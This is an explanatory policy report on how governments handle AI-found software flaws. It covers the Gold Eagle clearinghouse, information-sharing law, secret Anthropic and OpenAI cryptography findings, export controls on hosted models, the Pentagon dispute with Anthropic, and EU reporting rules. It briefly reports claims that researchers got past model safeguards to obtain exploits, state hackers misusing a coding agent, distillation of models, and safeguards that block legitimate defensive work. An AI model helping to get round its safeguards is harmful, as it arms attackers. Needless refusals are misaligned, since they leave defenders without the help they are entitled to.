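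Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first month, according to FDD (2026), and finders were outpacing the people who had to check and patch them.

A flaw sent to Gold Eagle passes through several stages.

1. Intake. Software takes in reports from AI-assisted searches, checks whether each flaw is real and removes duplicates. Gold Eagle also tries to stop participants from wasting effort by scanning the same code.
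2. Priority. A team of industry and government engineers decides which flaws matter most, a White House official told reporters at the launch.
3. Disclosure. Gold Eagle sends selected flaws to VINCE, a platform where finders, makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw privately.
4. Repair. The maker writes a patch, and the clearinghouse helps to get word of it to the people who run the software.

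Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built VINCE. Its CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, runs the platform. Accounts differ on whether VINCE also takes in the reports. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it does, while K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that passes some reports on to VINCE. The K&L Gates account fits CISA's guidance better, since CISA tells people with non-AI reports to keep using VINCE.

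Unlike China's two-day rule, Gold Eagle is voluntary at every stage, but both give the government a central collection of unpatched flaws.

### Could the military use what companies submit?

Nothing in the published rules clearly stops it.

The military has close ties to the clearinghouse. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, described its work as bringing "a wartime footing to the cyber domain". The order requires the Treasury to consult the director of the NSA, and *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists the director as a member. The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Department of War, and such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. K&L Gates notes that this duty may conflict with what companies expect when they submit something in confidence,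 although it probably doesn't require the institute to hand over every report.

By the end of July the government had published no rules on the confidentiality of submissions. Even if the Vulnerabilities Equities Process applied to a flaw that a company had volunteered, it wouldn't settle the matter, because its board can vote to keep the flaw secret.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to barring federal agencies from using reported flaws for spying. It limits how agencies may use the threat information that companies share under it, which can include a description of a flaw. Agencies may use the information to protect computers, to identify threats and flaws, and for a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into a foreign government's computers is not a listed purpose. An agency might argue that spying on hackers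 helps to identify threats, but that would stretch the text. The larger problem is that the limit covers only submissions that qualify under the act, and K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform qualifies.

No public evidence shows that any American agency has used a flaw from Gold Eagle in an attack. There was also no public evidence that individual flaws in China's databases had been used in attacks, and the suspicion there rests on documents that show an office of the intelligence service receiving the data. The NSA's role in Gold Eagle is openly stated but vague. The NSA would also have less time to use a flaw if the clearinghouse quickly reported it to the maker of the affected product.

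An American company that distrusts the NSA can also avoid the risk altogether by reporting a flaw to the product's maker and skipping Gold Eagle. Chinese law requires makers to report flaws to the industry ministry.

### Doubts about Gold Eagle

In August, a month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked specialists what they expected of Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security firm Corridor, saw no need for it. He said Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and the administration had hollowed out the agency. He wanted the government to restaff it.

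Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on disclosure for many years, thought Gold Eagle could be useful if it filtered out bad reports and got fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had the money for enough analysts, and without them reports could wait for weeks or months. She also expected researchers around the world to keep scanning whatever they liked, so Gold Eagle could at best stop government agencies from duplicating one another's work.

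Several specialists thought the Treasury was the wrong department to lead, since it lacks the relationships with researchers that CISA and the CERT Coordination Center have built. Large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model, which may explain the choice.

Dan Lorenc, who heads the software firm Chainguard, thought AI-assisted finders had become much better at weeding out false reports, so checking reports was no longer the main problem. He saw more value in the government telling people which flaws mattered and what to do about them. Chainguard runs a rival coordination project, which gives Lorenc some reason to prefer a modest role for the government. His point is still a good one, since the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits.

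A store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target. Luta Security asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations if they could hit one "bug jackpot". A spy who broke into VINCE would find flaws that somebody had already checked and ranked by importance.

Moussouris urged the government to record, before Gold Eagle grew, how fast makers were patching flaws, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the program had helped. As of early December, the government doesn't seem to have published such a baseline or a count of the flaws fixed because of Gold Eagle. The White House said in July that intake had begun, which is evidence that the program was active but doesn't show whether it was working.

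In September, CISA ended its weekly summaries of new flaws to concentrate on the most dangerous ones, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026). *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's response to flaws, announced her departure in October. CISA is supposed to supply much of Gold Eagle's expertise, and it has lost an experienced manager in Gold Eagle's first months, though neither change proves that Gold Eagle is failing.

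### The law that makes sharing safer

A company that tells the government about a flaw takes some legal risks. If a bank reports a flaw in its payment software, a customer might use the report in a lawsuit, a regulator might use it as evidence of poor security, or a journalist might request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

The 2015 act reduces these risks for companies that meet its conditions. It protects them from liability for sharing threat information, exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and keeps the sharing from breaching antitrust law. Sharing doesn't waive legal privilege, so a company can still keep related advice from its lawyers confidential. But the act doesn't cover harm caused by the flaw itself. If criminals use the flaw to steal customers' money, the customers can still sue the company over the theft.

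At the launch of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, an official said it would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the act expire, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, with further lapses between them.

One of these was due to end on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending bill extended the protections until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Without a vote, the act would lapse at the end of that week.

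Senator Rand Paul is the main obstacle to a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. He chairs the committee responsible and insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The administration wants a renewal for several years. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked for one until 2035. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate next year, which should make a longer renewal easier.

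The short extensions do some harm even when they pass on time. A company's lawyers can't promise that the act will cover a report made three months from now, so the safest advice is to tell the maker about the flaw but not the government.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

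A weakness like this doesn't fit the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. Copy Fail was an error in one program that its maintainers could fix, but the December weaknesses are in the mathematics. Thousands of products may rely on the same algorithm, so no single maker can patch it, and replacing it everywhere takes years. Someone has to warn all those users at once, and a government is better placed than most to do that.

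The warning went badly. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how dire speculation spread in the absence of fuller information from officials. The NSA and the other two bodies issued their joint statement partly to calm the reaction.

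So the secrecy has a drawback, but naming the algorithms could have done more harm by telling attackers where to look. The NSA's advice to move to the new standards also makes sense without the names.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November it announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Anthropic seems to publish when a finding is harmless for now and to go through the government when it might not be.

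### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to stay with a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The request came weeks before the public warnings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

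The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Some request was probably made, since two news organisations reported it from their own sources, but its wording isn't public. The wording matters because asking a company to move sensitive work to a smaller team is much milder than asking it to stop.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objected to slowing the research. In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger. She supports careful disclosure but thinks no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If American researchers stop, Chinese researchers may find the same weaknesses and have no reason to warn American banks.

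Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one, because if the main danger is theft, a few weeks spent securing the results could deny a rival a shortcut and lose little. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her in their statement, both have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. They also say they have restricted access to the findings, so they accept part of the NSA's concern.

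### A voluntary route and a legal duty

The US government had known about the weaknesses for some time before the public heard of them in December. VandeHei writes that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. China's reporting rules also let its government learn of flaws before the public does. The table compares the US and Chinese routes.

| | A Chinese maker with a flaw in its product | Anthropic and OpenAI with the cryptographic weaknesses |
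|---|---|---|
| Duty to tell the government | Yes | No |
| Deadline | Two days | None (the companies say they reported "promptly") |
| Who hears first | The industry ministry, along with any affected supplier | The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| When the public may hear | After a repair, unless the authorities publish sooner | When the companies decide, after consulting officials |
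| Penalty for silence | A warning, then fines | None |

If Anthropic had wanted to publish everything in September against officials' wishes, no reporting law would have stopped it, though officials could have applied a lot of pressure. The same administration had forced the company to take two models offline in June, so Anthropic may not have felt that its cooperation was entirely voluntary.

Voluntary reporting also depends on who finds the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI talk to the government regularly and have reputations to protect. A small firm that found the same flaw with a downloaded model might tell nobody, or sell it. A legal duty to report would cover that firm too, but officials would struggle to enforce it because they can't easily punish a firm for not reporting a flaw they don't know exists.

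A statute, unlike goodwill, could limit what the government does with a report, for example by barring intelligence agencies from using it before the public has a remedy. China's rules contain no such limit, and none has been published for the arrangement behind the December announcement. Such a limit matters more for cryptography than for most flaws, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and a weakness in an old algorithm could let it read messages that it recorded years ago. The agency did urge everyone to move quickly to the new standards. That is some evidence that it puts defence first here, since the move would gradually stop its own codebreakers from using the same weaknesses.

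## Who may use the strongest models, and who decides?

Congress has not passed a law on who may use an AI model that can break into computers. Developers decide, but since June 2026 the executive branch has sometimes told them whom to serve and when. It has done this through a voluntary review programme and binding export controls.

### What developers restrict on their own

In April, only the roughly 50 organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to all users and kept Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The November versions keep this split, and organisations can apply for Mythos, which blocks fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable.

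OpenAI sorts its users in a similar way. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which began in February, people who verify their identity, or whose employers apply on their behalf, get fewer refusals when they do defensive work.

These schemes also hinder honest users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. The safeguards probably hinder defenders most when they need to confirm that a flaw is dangerous, because this can require a working exploit, as it did with the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source library might get a list of suspicious lines from Fable but no proof of which ones are dangerous. Mythos could provide that proof, but it is offered to organisations, and the volunteer may not belong to one.

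Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study misuse. A company that uses Fable to look for flaws in its own secret code may therefore leave a record of unpatched ones on Anthropic's machines for a month. Anthropic says the policy has "real costs" in its dealings with customers.

Still, the split gives the public more access than the April list did. An ordinary programmer could not use Mythos Preview at all, but can use Fable for anything its safeguards allow.

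### The classified test and the 30 days

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 adds a government review. Its text, in the Federal Register, sets out a process with several steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
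3. If the model counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as a period before public release. The order's wording allows a longer wait, because the government gets access first, then the trusted partners, then the public. An earlier draft, from May, would have given the government up to 90 days. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

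Designation by itself does not oblige the developer to do anything, since section 3(c) rules out a compulsory licence. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Designation could widen access, since section 2(c) directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

But section 3(c) limits only section 3. It does not affect the powers over exports Congress had already given the Commerce Department, and the department used those powers ten days after the president signed the order.

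### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June, a few days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

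Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. An email address and a credit card don't reveal nationality, and a French engineer on a work visa in Ohio would have counted as foreign. So the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses with the models built into their work stopped mid-task.

Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to inform one company, usually in private, that particular exports need a licence. It has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds:

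- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The worry about foreign intelligence services was reasonable. Anthropic had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent for espionage in 2025, and Mayer Brown accepts that the worry has a factual basis in the public record. It is much harder to justify using a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to stop a Canadian accountant from using Fable. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

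The government did not publish the letter or fully explain it. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, a US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find zero-days and write exploits. Anthropic said the letter contained no such details. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. If that was all, the government had recalled a product over a capability that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and officials may have known more than they told the company.

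On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the approved partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes some sense if the government cared mainly about who used the models, since officials could check a list of power companies and banks but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable.

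The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable became available abroad again the next day with tighter safeguards, Woodward and Rogoyski report. It's unclear exactly what Anthropic agreed to. Forlini writes that the administration worked with the company to strengthen security before the models came back, so the tighter safeguards were probably the main condition. If so, they also burdened defenders, whose legitimate requests resemble an attacker's.

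### Why it was new to treat remote use as an export

Exporting software usually means sending someone a copy, or giving a foreigner the code or technical knowledge behind it. Someone who uses Fable over the internet gets neither, because the model's weights stay on the machines that run it for Anthropic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, advised companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau power over remote use. Mayer Brown points out that such a bill would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power.

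The letter also stretched the meaning of "technology", which the export regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use a product. The letter did not identify the product. Even the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, did not cover access to a running model. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

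The government does have a good practical argument that a rule covering only weights misses much of the danger, because a spy who wants a browser exploit can ask a hosted model for one without having the weights. That is a strong reason for Congress to pass the bill, but a weaker reason to read the old law as though the bill had already passed.

Under the broad reading, the controls could cover far more than two models. An American firm that sells a flaw-finding tool through the cloud might need a licence for its foreign customers, or for a foreign engineer in its own office. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the government was concerned only with models that can produce attacks. The law firm suggests that the bureau publish technical thresholds so that developers know in advance whether a control applies to them.

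The courts have not settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal powers. The case was still pending when the department withdrew the directive on 30 June. Because the withdrawal left Legion with little to win, a court would normally dismiss the case as moot. The department could therefore send a similar directive to another developer even though no judge had ruled on the first.

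### Is the review voluntary?

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, as the government had asked. OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news". The company said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after announcing it.

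Several critics concluded that the government was now licensing models without admitting it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed to the delay after seeing what happened to Anthropic. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes the order as a preapproval scheme that is voluntary in name only. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

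The description fits June and July quite well. The government asked for a delay just after showing what it could do to a company it was worried about, and it got the delay. But a licensing authority can also refuse, and neither episode ended in a permanent refusal. The longer interruption, Fable's, lasted less than three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger objection is that, without published criteria or a right of appeal, an administration could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's for political reasons.

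Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

### The framework since August

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

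Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. A covered model is a closed one that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment, the developer limits its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials asked for models close to their final form, which should make the tests more informative but also makes any problems they find more expensive to fix.

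The framework seems narrower than the order because it leaves out open models, while the order covers any model with advanced cyber ability, however it is released. The framework also seems vaguer about who decides. The order gives the decision to the NSA's director, but officials from several offices take part in the framework's review. A developer can't tell from public documents whether its next model will qualify.

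There is little public evidence of how the framework has worked in practice. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency was talking to many companies. He did not name them or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, so his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

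A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read it, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers may not suffer much for now, since the framework excludes their models. The secrecy is worse for a young company building its first top-level closed model. The company might have to plan a launch without knowing whether to allow a month for government review, while OpenAI and Anthropic know what officials expect.

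### When the state objects to a developer's limits

In the June dispute, the government thought Anthropic had made its models too widely available, whereas the Pentagon had thought the company was too strict in an older dispute.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began to remove Claude from its systems. It also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, but required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic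 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Department of War sent two letters under different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
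| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (13 October) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage. OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) records that the Pentagon still classified the company as a risk a week later. The Pentagon was not necessarily defying Lin, because her ruling did not decide the case in Washington.

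The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, held that Hegseth had not violated the supply-chain statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. As of mid-November, the court had not ruled on the request for a rehearing, so that designation remained in force.

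The Pentagon argues that it can't rely on a supplier that might "pull the plug" because of its ideological views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military has good reason to avoid a tool that its maker can switch off in wartime. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without also barring its contractors from working with Anthropic. And when parts of the NSA suddenly lost access to Mythos 5 in June, it was because of the Commerce Department's export dispute with Anthropic, not the company's views on weapons or surveillance.

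Neither of Anthropic's two red lines forbids breaking into foreign computers. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a developer can set terms for the state at all. If the Washington ruling stands, any developer that sells to the military will know that it may lose far more than one contract by insisting on a limit.

### What agencies may do that the public may not

The NSA has carve-outs from the dispute and already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, according to *New York Times* reporting that Defense One summarises. Current and former officials said the agency uses the model to test the defences of US military networks and is evaluating how well it can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

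This is the clearest public evidence that an American agency is preparing to use a frontier model for attack. It doesn't show that the NSA has used Mythos to break into anything, since finding a weakness is an earlier step. The same experiments could also help the agency estimate what an enemy with a similar model could do to American networks. The anti-hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work, but a private company that probed a Chinese ministry's network without permission would risk prosecution under it.

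In June, the administration directed intelligence and defence bodies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It also encouraged them to buy from several suppliers, which would make them less dependent on any one developer's terms. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. He added that humans would always check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law.

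The NSA therefore has a conflict of interest in the review. Its director decides which models count as covered, and the agency can then get early access to a tool its own hackers would like to use. The order makes access subject to "use" requirements but leaves the details to the unpublished framework. An agreement might allow only testing, or it might let the agency spend the 30 days searching foreign systems for flaws before defenders outside government have the model. For comparison, OpenAI's search of Linux took about 30 hours.

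Chinese agencies don't need an arrangement like this for the models Chinese companies publish, because they can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 and run it without telling the developer. A company's ties to the state matter more for systems it keeps to itself, such as the flaw-finding agents built by 360, which is a top-tier partner of the Ministry of State Security's flaw database. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so an agency would have a legal basis for asking Z.ai or Moonshot for an unreleased model. Much less is publicly known about whether any agency has done so than about the NSA and Mythos.

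### Limits on closed models when open ones are free

The June directive showed that a government can switch off Fable in an afternoon, but it can't switch off an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The White House told developers in August that its testing programme would not include open-weight models, and the framework reportedly says that nothing in it restricts such models after release.

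There is still a case for testing open-weight models before release. Officials who find a problem in a closed model can ask the developer to fix or withdraw it later, but with an open model they can act only before release. The framework therefore leaves out the models for which early testing would be most useful. But the best open models are Chinese, and Moonshot is unlikely to submit its next model to the NSA. A rule that covered only American open-weight developers would burden the weaker competitors and exempt the strongest.

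Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to the fight over encryption in the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had lifted most of the controls by 2000.

The comparison with encryption is good but not perfect, because an encryption program could fit on a floppy disk and a frontier model can't. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A lone criminal is unlikely to own that many chips. He could rent them, but the cloud company might notice what he was doing. An intelligence service or a large criminal group could afford its own.

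So limiting access to American models mostly gains time, recently about six or seven months. That time is useful only to organisations that had access from the start. A small hospital outside Glasswing may have spent those months waiting for software makers to send it patches.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation could shorten even that delay. A company sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without access to the strong model's weights. If the strong model's output includes its reasoning, the company can train on that too, and the new model can learn some of the method as well.

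In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies in China were distilling American frontier models. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the agencies regard distillation as an attack on the model. The agencies have an interest in tighter controls, and their warning doesn't establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from copying. Developers everywhere also train on published research and on their own models' output.

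Restricting access should make distillation harder, because anyone copying a model needs many of its answers. They would have to get Mythos's answers through an approved organisation, where unusual traffic is easier to spot. They can open ordinary accounts to use Fable, but its safeguards block many of the cyber answers they would most want to copy. That would fit Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits, although Moonshot may just have put less effort into training it to write them.

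The protection is incomplete because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came largely from general progress in coding and reasoning. Fable answers ordinary programming questions, and a company can distil those answers into a model that is better at programming. It can then train that model further on published exploits, which American developers don't control.

A developer that catches a company copying its model can close that company's accounts, but suing one in Beijing is unlikely to achieve much. The Commerce Department's June reading of export law would have given the government a stronger remedy. Under that reading, every answer to a foreign user is an export, so answering a Chinese company's questions without a licence would be illegal. The department could make American developers screen for such customers, but it would first have to defend its reading in court.

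## How do other countries' rules fit in or collide?

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union have had to tell European authorities about flaws in their products that attackers are already using. This duty is much narrower than China's. Britain has no general reporting duty, and Russia has been planning a very broad one but doesn't seem to have passed it. A company that works in several of these places may have to report a flaw to one government within two days, while another requires it to apply for a licence first.

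### The EU's reporting duty

The duty is part of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of digital products. It took effect as planned, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, launched the platform that receives the reports the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from the Irish national authority, NCSC Ireland, also lists the duty as in force from that date.

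The European Union (2026) requires a maker to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. The law's preamble adds that makers shouldn't have to report flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. OpenAI's agents built 948 working Linux exploits in October, but those discoveries alone didn't require any reports in Europe.

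The deadlines are in the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024):

- Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, the maker sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours of learning about it, the maker describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do.
- Within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available, the maker sends a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, with anything it knows about the attacker.

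The maker must also warn affected users. If it breaks Article 14, it can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Each report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions. That team passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is sold. A manufacturer that picks the wrong country may have to file again.

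The reporting duty is less clear when many products share the same code. If the duty had existed in May, when attackers were using Copy Fail, a company selling Linux-based routers in Europe might have had to report the flaw even if nobody had attacked its routers. The definition requires only that someone has exploited the flaw in some system. But the preamble describes a breach that results from a flaw in one of the maker's own products, which suggests that the router company would not have had to report it.

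The EU's reporting trigger resembles the American idea of a "known exploited" vulnerability, and *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) discusses the two together, but they serve different purposes. CISA publishes its list of known exploited flaws so that federal agencies know what to patch, while manufacturers send their EU reports to the authorities in confidence.

Makers have to type each notification into a web form, because the first version of the platform can't take reports directly from a company's software. This would be unworkable if AI discoveries triggered the duty to report. It may be manageable for exploited flaws, since Google counted only 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. But the duty also seems to cover flaws that attackers first exploit after a patch is released, which Google's count leaves out. The organisations that support open-source projects don't have to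 report until December 2027.

### When a report can wait

The maker can't postpone its own report, but the national team that receives it may delay sharing it with other countries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this if sharing the report would do more harm than good and restrictions on handling it wouldn't be enough. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

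- The maker expects to offer a patch or other remedy within 72 hours. If it misses that target, the team has to share the report.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an exploit.
- The team can tell its counterparts enough to protect their networks without sending everything.
- The team is acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure.

A team may also withhold a report from another country's team if hackers have broken into that team's systems or it can't keep secrets, and from everyone if the platform is compromised.

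ENISA normally receives the report at once, but it gets only an outline if the maker states, for example, that attackers have used the flaw in just one EU country or that sharing the details would create an imminent high risk.

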